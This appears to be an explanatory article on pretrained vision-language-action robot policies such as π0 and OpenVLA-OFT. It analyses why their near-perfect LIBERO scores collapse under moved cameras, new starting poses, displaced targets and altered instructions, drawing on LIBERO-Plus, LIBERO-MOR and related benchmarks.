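# Memorized motions and the brittleness of pretrained robot policies when the scene changes

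## How robot policies are trained and scored

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a program that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". Engineers make one by taking a vision-language model, a neural network trained on web data to connect pictures with text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Research groups have released many VLAs since 2024, and the best of them complete more than 95% of the trials on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which most of the field reports its results. In 2025 and 2026, several groups moved an object, a camera or the arm's starting position in LIBERO's scenes, and the same policies often failed. How much we can conclude from either finding depends on how researchers train these policies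 and on what the benchmark counts as success.

### From images to movement

The control loop is easiest to follow in π0, a model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024. It takes in two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. Typically a fixed third-person camera views the whole scene and another camera is mounted on the robot's wrist. The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of consecutive movements predicted all at once, which for π0 is 50 movements long. Each movement is a few numbers. OpenVLA, an earlier model, uses seven: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it, and one to control the gripper.

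The robot carries out only some of the 50 movements before computing a new chunk from fresh images. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran the first 16 on arms that take 20 commands a second, which gives one new observation every 0.8 seconds. On robots that take 50 commands a second, they ran 25 movements, or half a second's worth. Within a chunk the arm moves without feedback from the cameras, so if somebody slides a bottle aside just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps moving towards the old spot until the next one. Other systems use other lengths, and according to Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, the usual practice is to execute the entire chunk before the policy receives a new observation.

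Chunks make the motion more consistent from one moment to the next and limit compounding error, in which a small slip takes the arm somewhere the training data never covered, which makes the next prediction worse, and the slips add up. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed OpenVLA to produce eight movements at once instead of one, and its success rate (the share of trials in which the robot completes the task) on LIBERO's longest tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%.

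### Training by imitation

π0 began as PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Black and colleagues then trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, mostly their own, from seven types of robot doing 68 tasks. Last came fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of demonstrations for the job at hand. A demonstration is a recorded example of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. The simplest jobs needed 5 hours of such recordings and the hardest 100 or more. The reasoning behind this order is that broad, messy data contain mistakes and recoveries, which careful demonstrations lack, while careful demonstrations teach fluent execution.

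The learning rule for the robot data is imitation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write it as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the robot's observation at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of movements that followed. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as likely as possible. The formula has no term for a bottle or a basket, or for whether the task succeeded. Any cue that predicts the recorded movements improves the fit, whether or not the person steering the robot relied on it.

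Kim and colleagues saw the consequences on a physical two-armed robot. In one task the instruction named one of three ingredients to scoop, and in another it named one of three vegetables to put in a pot. Their fine-tuned policy approached the requested item 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They attributed this to misleading regularities in the images and fixed it by adding a component that feeds the instruction into the layers that process the images.

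Models also differ in how they produce the numbers in a chunk. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts a word. π0 uses flow matching, in which the network is trained on demonstrated chunks blended with random noise and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. To produce a new chunk, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps, each in the direction it predicts from the current images and instruction.

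Seven models recur in the robustness studies:

- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters; *OpenVLA* (2024) reports training it on 970,000 robot demonstrations, with one camera image as input and one movement at a time as output.
- OpenVLA-OFT is the version by Kim and colleagues, which predicts eight movements together and as plain numbers instead of bins.
- π0 is the flow-matching model described above, with 3.3 billion parameters.
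- π0-FAST drops flow matching: Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, compress each chunk with the same transform that JPEG uses for images, and the model predicts the compressed code piece by piece, like text.
- π0.5 builds on π0 with added data from other robots and the web, and it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.
- GR00T N1.7 is an open model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA (2026) released in April; it has 3 billion parameters, and NVIDIA pretrained it on some 32,000 hours of real and 8,000 hours of simulated data.
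- SmolVLA, from the company Hugging Face, is small enough to train on a single graphics processor, and its robot pretraining used fewer than 30,000 recordings contributed by hobbyists and laboratories.

### LIBERO

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the *LIBERO* benchmark to study lifelong learning, which concerns whether a robot that learns tasks one after another retains the old ones and learns new ones faster. VLA researchers use the same tasks and demonstrations but don't train on the tasks in sequence. They fine-tune on the demonstrations and then test on the same tasks.

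LIBERO has 130 tasks, all for one simulated arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Researchers now usually divide them into five suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls and the instruction identifies the right one by its position, as in "pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin" (*Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning*, 2025). In LIBERO-Object, each task involves a different object. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and varies only what the robot should do with them. These three suites have ten tasks each. LIBERO-90 has 90 short tasks, and LIBERO-Long has ten longer ones. VLA papers mostly report on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, so a typical score covers 40 tasks with 50 trials each.

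The simulator checks whether the scene meets set conditions, for example that the salad dressing is in the basket. A trial succeeds if the conditions hold at any moment before time runs out. The arm's route is not scored.

| Model | LIBERO score listed by Kim and colleagues (2025) | LIBERO score measured by Grachev and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | – |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 90.6% |
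| π0 | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | – |
| SmolVLA | – | 82.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | – | 94.9% |
| π0.5 | – | 97.7% |

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) produced the newer column in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* by running publicly available trained copies of each model for 2,000 trials. Their π0 scored 22 points below the figure in the older column, which Kim and colleagues had taken from earlier work. A LIBERO score therefore describes a particular set of trained weights run in a particular way, and is a poor guide to the model's design. Small differences between the top scores also mean little. Kim and colleagues tested their policy at several points in training and reported the best result, which raises the figure slightly, and with 2,000 trials chance alone can move a score in the low nineties by about 1.2 points either way. Comparing one trained copy with itself, before and after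 a change to the scene, avoids most of these problems.

A more basic limit is that the test differs little from the training data. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a modified version of the benchmark, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a task by its instruction, visual surroundings, objects, initial object layout and success condition. They point out that LIBERO changes only the layout between training and test, and only by shifts too small to notice by eye.

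A policy can also learn some benchmark tasks without an instruction that describes them. Liu and colleagues compared policies that received an encoding of the instruction with policies that received only a label such as "Task 5". On LIBERO-Long the two learned new tasks about equally well (0.48 against 0.50 on the benchmark's measure), and the difference was not statistically significant. Those were small policies without a pretrained vision-language model, so the result does not carry over directly to VLAs.

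### Two policies with the same score

In the LIBERO task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", a bottle-finding policy would locate the bottle in the current image and send the gripper there. A place-returning policy would send the gripper to the bottle's training place, its location in the demonstrations, using the instruction only to look up that place.

Let $p$ be the bottle's position in the test scene and $\bar{p}$ its position in training. A policy that finds the bottle moves the gripper to $p$, while one that returns to the training position moves it to $\bar{p}$ and misses by $|p-\bar{p}|$. An open gripper is wider than a bottle, so a grasp still works if the miss is smaller than some slack $r$. Where LIBERO's shifts keep $|p-\bar{p}|$ below $r$, both policies grasp the bottle, drop it in the basket and get full marks, so more trials of the same kind would not distinguish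 them.

Changing the scene can:

| Scene | Bottle-finding policy | Place-returning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO test | succeeds | succeeds |
| Dimmer light | succeeds | succeeds |
| Bottle on the other side of the table | succeeds | closes on empty air |
| Bottle and soup can exchanged | succeeds | puts the soup in the basket |

A nuisance change alters the scene or the wording of the instruction but leaves the demonstrated motion correct. Examples are dimmer light, a paraphrased instruction and a moved camera. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that a new viewpoint changes how the scene looks but not the task or the dynamics of the arm's actions. A counterfactual change, such as moving the bottle or swapping it with the soup, requires a different motion. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another altered version of the benchmark, consists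 largely of nuisance changes, while *LIBERO-PRO* also includes counterfactual ones.

A change in the arm's starting pose does not fit neatly into either class. The bottle has not moved, but LIBERO's demonstrations record each movement relative to the hand's current position, so repeating the same movements from a new start leaves the hand in the wrong place.

The two kinds of change support different conclusions. A policy that still succeeds under new lighting may be finding the bottle, or it may use the image so little that lighting hardly matters. In the table, the place-returning policy passes this test as easily as the other policy. A policy that fails under new lighting depends on appearance in some unwanted way, but the failure doesn't show where the policy would have sent the arm. Only a counterfactual change puts the bottle and its usual place in different locations, which makes it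 possible to see which one the policy reaches for.

Even then, a success rate alone doesn't show why a policy failed. If the score falls to zero when a bottle is moved, the arm may have gone to the bottle's old position, or it may have reached the bottle but lacked the skill for a grasp that no demonstration covered. Moving competently to the wrong target is a candidate for goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Telling these cases apart requires a record of where the gripper went. Zhou and colleagues provide some initial evidence of this kind. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper there.

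## Success rates when one feature of the scene changes: LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei, Siyin Wang and colleagues compared ten policies on LIBERO's standard scenes and on versions with one feature changed. They released the work in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The policies completed between 76.5% and 97.6% of trials in the standard scenes. On average, moving the third-person camera lowered their success rates by 62 percentage points, starting the arm in a different pose lowered them by 60, and changing the background textures lowered them by 23.

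### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues wrote a program that generates altered versions of the 40 tasks in the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. It produced 500 versions for each combination of suite and kind of change, or 14,000 in total.

| Kind of change | What the program alters |
|---|---|
| Camera | The third-person camera only: up to twice its usual distance, a shift of 15° to 75° around the scene, or a turn of 2° to 10° on the spot |
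| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start, by random offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Instruction | The wording, which a language model rewrites |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface, from a collection of 950 |
| Sensor noise | Motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass |
| Layout | Extra objects from a set of 416, or a new position and orientation for the target object |

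Some rewritten instructions add chatter, and others replace a name with a description, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". When the program moves a target, it keeps the relations that the instruction mentions, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stays next to it.

All but two of these are nuisance changes. The displaced target, which makes up only part of the layout category, is a counterfactual change, and the new starting pose falls between the two classes.

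Each score averages over changes of very different strengths within one kind. A camera turned by 2° and a camera shifted 75° around the table both count as a moved camera. The abstract describes success falling from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations", but that phrase fits some of these trials much better than others.

### What each change costs

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for five of the ten policies.

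| | OpenVLA | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76.5 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Camera | 1.1 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| Instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Light | 4.4 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Sensor noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
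| Layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 72.3 |

π0 is the most lopsided case. New light, new textures and blurred images each left it near 79%, but it completed only 15.8% of trials with a moved camera and 6.6% from a new starting pose. Across all ten policies the average losses were 62 points for the camera, 60 for the starting pose, 40 for sensor noise, 30 each for layout and light, 25 for the instruction and 23 for the background. The starting pose hurt every policy badly, with losses between 45 and 88 points. The other averages hide large differences. OpenVLA-OFT lost 5 points to new backgrounds, while WorldVLA, a model that also learns to predict the next camera image, lost 65.

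The last two columns nearly isolate the effect of the wrist camera. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT that sees only the third-person view. Under a moved camera, it succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the version with both views. This makes sense because the program moves only the third-person camera, so the wrist camera keeps the view it had in training. But a wrist camera doesn't guarantee this protection. π0 also receives wrist images and scored about as badly as the third-person-only OpenVLA-OFT, while its close relative π0-FAST scored 66.4%.

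LIBERO-Plus also credits varied pretraining data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST. The results for noise fit that explanation, but the results for the starting pose don't, because π0's success rate fell more there than that of any other policy in the study.

The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* describes a small test on a physical robot, where success rates varied less between types of change than in simulation. The robot picked up cookies in 66.7% of trials normally and in 26.7% to 46.7% under six of the changes. New backgrounds lowered success as much as a moved camera, and a different starting pose was among the milder problems. The rates at each strength of change differ in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests about five trials per setting, so the ranking of the changes means little.

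### Moved targets and missing images

Because new backgrounds lowered success so little, Fei and colleagues asked whether the policies had learned to focus on the objects relevant to the task. They split the layout category into extra objects and displaced targets. Extra objects barely lowered the success of π0, π0-FAST, WorldVLA, RIPT-VLA (OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning) and UniVLA (a policy that learns abstract actions from video before learning a robot's own commands). Displacing the target lowered their success sharply. The researchers concluded that the policies had memorized positions instead of learning what the objects are.

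A policy that returns to where the object was in training would produce this pattern, but so would one that finds the moved object and fails at an unfamiliar grasp. The displacement result therefore supports memorization as an explanation but doesn't establish it. A single layout score, such as π0's 70.4%, also combines a test that the first kind of policy would pass with one it would fail.

Several policies lost only about 10 points under new lighting, and Fei and colleagues ran blackout experiments to find out why. When they replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person view and left the wrist camera on, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. They attribute the small losses to the wrist camera, which keeps supplying stable close-range information about shapes and contact, while light mostly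 alters the third-person view. OpenVLA, WorldVLA and Nora (a smaller model of 3 billion parameters) have no wrist camera, and their success rates fell by between 50 and 72 points under new lighting.

The wrist camera can only be part of the explanation. When the lighting changed, the standard OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell 11 points. Without the wrist camera it fell 27 points, while the success rate of the original OpenVLA, which also uses only one camera view, fell 72.

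The total blackout shows that the policies don't play back a motion from the instruction alone. It shows little more, because an all-black picture resembles nothing in the training data and could make a policy fail regardless of how it normally uses its images. Success with only the wrist camera also doesn't prove that the policy located the object. A policy that moves to the object's training position still needs information about how far along the motion it is, and the wrist view may well provide that.

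### Blank and replaced instructions

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by less than 16 percentage points. Fei and colleagues considered whether the policy understands paraphrases, picks out a few keywords, or hardly uses the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation was unlikely because some of the rewrites replace the keywords and success still barely dropped. To test the other two explanations, they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction.

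On LIBERO-Object the policy's success stayed largely the same, so the picture must have been enough to tell it which object to fetch without an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup". LIBERO-Plus describes the model as behaving in practice like a vision-action model, one that doesn't use language.

LIBERO-Plus then changed which object the robot was told to fetch. The scene stayed the same, but the instruction and the success condition named another item on the table, for example butter instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell to nearly zero. In nearly all the recordings examined, the robot carried out the original task. When told to fetch the butter, it put the soup in the basket, and when told to fetch the milk in another scene, it fetched the cream cheese.

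This behaviour is a scene shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not after the scene or the request changes. In a scene shortcut, the arm carries out the task usually done in that scene, whatever the instruction says. LIBERO-Plus describes what the robot did instead of the requested task, which is better evidence than a success rate alone, but it gives only examples and no count of how often this happened.

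The broader claim in LIBERO-Plus, that the policies tend to ignore instructions completely, goes further than its breakdown by suite supports. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of the LIBERO-Object trials but only 53.2% of those in LIBERO-Goal. Seven of the ten policies did worst on LIBERO-Goal when the wording changed. The ten tasks in that suite share one scene, so a policy has to identify the task from the instruction. The policies seem to have learned to use the instruction where the scene didn't determine the task, but in a way that new wording easily disrupts.

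Oddly, Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions caused a significant drop in success rate only on LIBERO-Long. Without an instruction, a policy cannot tell which of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks to perform, so its success rate there should also have dropped sharply, unless the starting images differ between tasks in some way the policy could detect.

### Two changes at once

Robots outside the laboratory rarely meet one change at a time. To measure whether two changes make each other worse, Fei and colleagues compare four success rates: $s_{00}$ with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ with one of them, and $s_{11}$ with both. Let $S$ be the sum of the four. If every condition gets the same number of trials, then $s_{11}/S$ is the share of all successes that come from trials with both changes, and $(s_{10}+s_{11})/S$ is the share that come from trials with the first change, alone or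 combined. The measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S}$$

This is the covariance, among successful trials, between the presence of one change and the presence of the other. A negative value means that successes with both changes are rarer than they would be if the changes had independent effects.

Suppose the success rates are 0.9 with no change, 0.6 with either change alone and 0.3 with both. Then $S = 2.4$, the share of successes with both changes is $0.3/2.4 = 0.125$, and each change is present in $0.9/2.4 = 0.375$ of the successes. So $\Delta = 0.125 - 0.375^2 \approx -0.016$. If the rate with both changes is 0.4 instead, $S$ becomes 2.5, the shares become 0.16 and 0.4, and $\Delta = 0.16 - 0.4^2 = 0$.

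A little algebra shows why 0.4 is the neutral value:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

The measure is zero exactly when $s_{11}/s_{10} = s_{01}/s_{00}$. In the example, one change cuts success to two thirds, from 0.9 to 0.6, and a second, independent change should cut it to two thirds again, which gives 0.4. Because the measure compares ratios, it can be negative even when the losses simply add. With rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for zero, one and two changes, each change lowers success by 0.3 whether or not the other is present, yet $\Delta$ is negative. A negative value alone therefore doesn't show that a second change lowers success by more percentage points than it would by itself.

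Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on six kinds of change and all fifteen pairs of them, with 2,000 trials for each. They left out rewritten instructions because they considered those scores deceptive. The third column below shows the joint rate that would make $\Delta$ zero, taking the policy's 97.1% in standard scenes as $s_{00}$.

| Pair of changes | Each alone | Both, if $\Delta$ were zero | Both, as measured |
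|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and sensor noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Layout and light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

For background and camera, $\Delta$ is about −0.016. The measured rate is below the neutral rate in all fifteen pairs, by 3 to 13 points. The paper's significance tests gave a p-value below 0.05 for twelve pairs, and five remain significant after a strict correction for running fifteen tests. That the shortfall appears in every pair is probably stronger evidence than any single test.

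In the main table, new backgrounds lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 5 points, but combined with a moved camera they lowered it more than either adding or multiplying the separate effects would predict. Adding predicts 46% success, and the policy achieved 37.7%. With a moved camera and a new starting pose, the separate losses add up to more than the policy's entire 97.1% success rate, so the measured 19.1% is better than adding predicts but worse than multiplying predicts. Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". That is a large claim to base on one policy, but single-change scores overstate how well this policy would do when several things change.

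### Retraining on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues also used the program to make training data. They replayed the movements recorded in the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the more than 20,000 runs that succeeded. They then used these runs to continue training a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had already been trained on all four suites together.

LIBERO-Plus tested the result on a filtered benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which later papers also use. It had started with 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most policies solved, and balanced the rest. The overall success rate on the filtered benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Much of the gain came from tasks with camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success also rose from 78.6% to 89.3% with sensor noise and from 68.7% to 77.6% with layout changes.

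So new training data can reduce the model's weakness to a moved camera, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends. The camera angles in the new data differ by only 5° from those in the test, so the 92.8% score is for viewpoints close to ones the policy was trained on.

Replaying a recorded movement also works only where that movement still completes the task, so the method is of little use beyond nuisance changes, which don't affect the movement needed. The training set included extra objects but no new starting poses. It also left out displaced targets, because automatically generated runs for them were unreliable. Success from new starting poses rose from 21.7% to 30.3% but remained by far the lowest score.

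### Newer models on the same test

On the 10,030 tasks, the best of the original ten policies, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%, and π0 scored 53.6%. By late 2026, policies were doing better with no training beyond general pretraining and LIBERO's standard demonstrations. *ResWAM* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen such policies. Its own model, which learns to predict how the image will change as well as what the arm should do, scored 81.1%, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 scored 74.9%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 80.0%, compared with 96.75% in the standard scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Flex-π* (2026) report the highest scores, 87.8% and about 88.6%.

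Rankings that combine success rates from different papers are unreliable. Fan and colleagues report 65.8% for π0.5, while *Faster-WAM* (2026), which takes its baseline figures from earlier papers, reports 85.7%.

| Success rate (%) | π0.5 in *ResWAM* | π0.5 in *Faster-WAM* | GR00T N1.6 in *ResWAM* | ResWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 43.2 | 75.4 | 64.4 | 52.3 |
| Starting pose | 49.4 | 77.5 | 38.4 | 71.0 |
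| Instruction | 71.1 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 89.9 |
| Light | 92.8 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Background | 86.2 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| Sensor noise | 48.0 | 89.7 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Layout | 79.4 | 85.7 | 74.9 | 83.2 |
| All 10,030 tasks | 65.8 | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.1 |

The two versions of π0.5 differ by 20 points overall and by 42 points on sensor noise. As with π0's two scores on standard LIBERO, the gap presumably comes from different trained copies or ways of running them. The order of difficulty is the same across the columns. Light and background are close to solved, while the camera and the starting pose remain among the weakest points, though policies no longer fail almost completely on them as they did in 2025. *ΔWAM* adds that its method doesn't by itself resolve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

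Researchers usually run each altered task once, which adds some noise to the results. Across all 10,030 tasks, chance moves the total success rate by less than half a percentage point, but a single run doesn't show whether a policy would solve the same task twice in a row. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample, or 1,506 tasks, so chance affects its totals more.

The difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus are only a rough guide to how hard the tasks are for other policies. Fei and colleagues set the levels by counting how many of four reference policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), a newer policy with a 69.2% overall success rate solved 53.3% of the level 5 tasks and failed about a fifth of the level 1 tasks. The levels therefore reflect what was hard for four policies from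 2024 and 2025, and partly luck.

A more serious limit is that most of the tasks don't require a policy to find an object that has moved. Only 1,525 of the 10,030 tasks change the layout, and some of those just add objects. In the other 8,505 (85%), the target is where it was in the demonstrations. A policy that returns to a memorized place could in principle pass all 8,505 if it coped well with unfamiliar images and starting poses. A rise from 54% to 88% is therefore real progress in coping with nuisance changes, but it could happen without any progress in finding objects.

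### A second test, with graded strengths

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies in November 2026. They defined 22 changes, each at three strengths, and ran 200 trials per setting on the same 40 LIBERO tasks. They separated results by strength, whereas the earlier benchmark pools them. The changes cover camera images, instruction wording, the robot's sense of its own position, delays and errors in carrying out commands, and the physical properties of objects.

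Every policy's average success rate fell by at least 34 percentage points. π0.5 went from 97.0% to 62.7%, GR00T N1.7 from 95.0% to 57.4% and OpenVLA-OFT from 92.5% to 48.6%. Covering part of the image lowered success rates the most overall.

The averages probably exaggerate the problem, because success fell sharply even under changes that a person would hardly notice. π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.0% under the faintest image noise and to 74.5% under JPEG compression at quality 90, and the other policies scored some 20 to 30 points below their clean results at the mildest image noise. π0.5 also scored 74.0%, 75.0% and 74.5% as the change in brightness grew more than sevenfold. Since the loss appeared at once and then didn't grow, I doubt that the policies are really this sensitive, and the pattern suggests that something else differed between the clean and altered runs. With extra objects, π0.5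 even improved as Chen and colleagues added more, from 75.5% with one to 93.0% with five.

Comparing the mild and strong settings of one change avoids this problem, since both belong to the altered runs.

| Change, from mild to strong | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 74.0% → 74.5% | 62.0% → 61.0% | 68.5% → 65.0% |
| Camera position and angle | 68.5% → 31.5% | 63.0% → 29.0% | 58.5% → 29.5% |
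| Motion blur | 65.0% → 0.5% | 63.0% → 53.0% | 56.0% → 2.0% |
| Errors in the reported hand position | 68.5% → 31.0% | 59.5% → 16.5% | 52.0% → 11.5% |

The contrast between light and viewpoint that Fei and colleagues found in 2025 also appears in these newer models, even with much smaller camera movements. The strongest setting, which turns the camera by at most 15° and moves it by at most 5 centimetres, halved the success rates of all three policies. Motion blur affected the policies differently. Between the mild and the strong setting, GR00T N1.7's success rate fell by 10 points, while the other two policies stopped working.

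The models differed even more when the wording changed. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the otherwise unchanged instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.5% of trials, while π0.5 completed 69.0%, about the same as under other mild changes. OpenVLA-OFT had seemed almost unaffected by wording when Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite its instructions, and some of those rewrites also added irrelevant context. Its tolerance evidently depends on the form of the extra words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it ignores language altogether.

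LIBERO-MOR has no counterpart to the new starting pose, since its errors affect only what the robot is told about where its arm is. It also keeps the goal of every task the same, as none of its 22 changes moves the target from its training position or asks for a different object.

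## Distractor objects, lighting and appearance in other studies

In *LIBERO-Plus*, adding objects to the table barely lowered the success rates of five policies. Other studies found that such distractors, which play no part in the task, can cut a policy's success rate by half or more. The disagreement matters because a policy that only returns to where the object was during training could ignore clutter as easily as one that identifies the requested object.

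### Factor studies before LIBERO-Plus

Researchers were changing one factor in the scene at a time before VLAs became common. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a physical robot that picked up objects named in an instruction, such as a Pepsi can. Its policy, trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations, succeeded in 91.7% of trials in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with new table surfaces and 45.8% with new camera angles.

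The team covered the table and the wall behind it with the same patterned paper, so the pattern alone can't explain why a new table surface caused a 39-point drop and a new background only a 3-point drop. Xie and colleagues suggest that backgrounds were easy because the training data already contained many of them.

They also found that two changes together were about as hard as the harder one alone. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table surface and 50.0% when new distractors were added as well. Each rate comes from 36 trials and the two differ by a single trial, which is too little data to show whether the effects compound. Independent effects would have given about 46%, only one or two trials below the measured rate. The evidence from simulation is stronger. For 16 of 21 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone, although these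 were simple imitation policies and not VLAs. In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, pairs of changes lowered success more than independent effects would predict.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors. Six factors are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it. The other eight are light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractors, camera position, friction and mass. The paper reports that single changes lowered success by 30% to 50%, and all changes together lowered it by more than 75%. These are relative losses, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts as 50%.

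Relative losses mean little for two of the five models because they completed only about 3% of trials even in the unchanged scene. The paper suggests that pretraining on real-world images may protect one of them, MVP-MLP, from distractors, but that model succeeded in 3.4% of trials without distractors and 3.8% with them. The results for PerAct and RVT, which use depth cameras to represent the scene in three dimensions, are better evidence. The table shows their success rates averaged over the 20 tasks.

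| Change | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Wall texture | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| All changes together | 7.2% | 6.4% |

Distractors affected RVT much more on some tasks than on others. They cut its success rate from 80% to 0% at scooping up a cube with a spatula and from 84% to 4% at dragging a block with a stick, but its success rate at closing a box stayed at 80%.

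To check the simulator, Pumacay and colleagues recreated four of the tasks on a physical arm with 3D-printed copies of the objects. They trained one PerAct model on real demonstrations and another in simulation, then compared how the two responded to each change. Overall, a straight line fitted to one set of scores accounted for 61.4% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.614). With distractors, the two models' success rates differed by less than 5 points. Changing the colour of the handled object lowered the real robot's success by 82.6%.

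A further check is weaker than the paper suggests. The team compared three of the benchmark's combinations of changes with three realistic scenes, such as a cluttered workbench, and reported a strong correlation in two of the three comparisons (R² values of 0.75, 0.01 and 0.83). But R² doesn't show direction, and the scores listed in the paper are negatively correlated in both of those cases. The realistic scenes were also harder, with average success rates of 12%, 46% and 20%, compared with 24%, 64% and 36% for the benchmark's combinations.

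### Approaching the right object and completing the task

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks designed to separate choosing an object from handling it. The study recorded whether the gripper ever came within a small radius of the requested object (which it calls intention), whether the gripper grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. Intention is a generous measure, because a gripper that passes the right object on its way to another also counts.

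The table gives their results for a π0 model fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

| Tasks | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Object to pick up is absent from BridgeV2 | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| Distractors | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% |
| Object described indirectly | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| Indirect description and distractors | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

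The categories contain different tasks, so the differences between rows only roughly indicate how much each change hurts performance. Still, the policy approached unfamiliar objects almost as reliably as familiar ones. Familiarity was also a poor predictor of grasping success. Policies generally grasped a Coke can, which is absent from BridgeV2, more often than a carrot, which is common there. Changing only where the object had to go sometimes changed the grasp success rate by up to 40 percentage points, although the grasp itself should have been the same.

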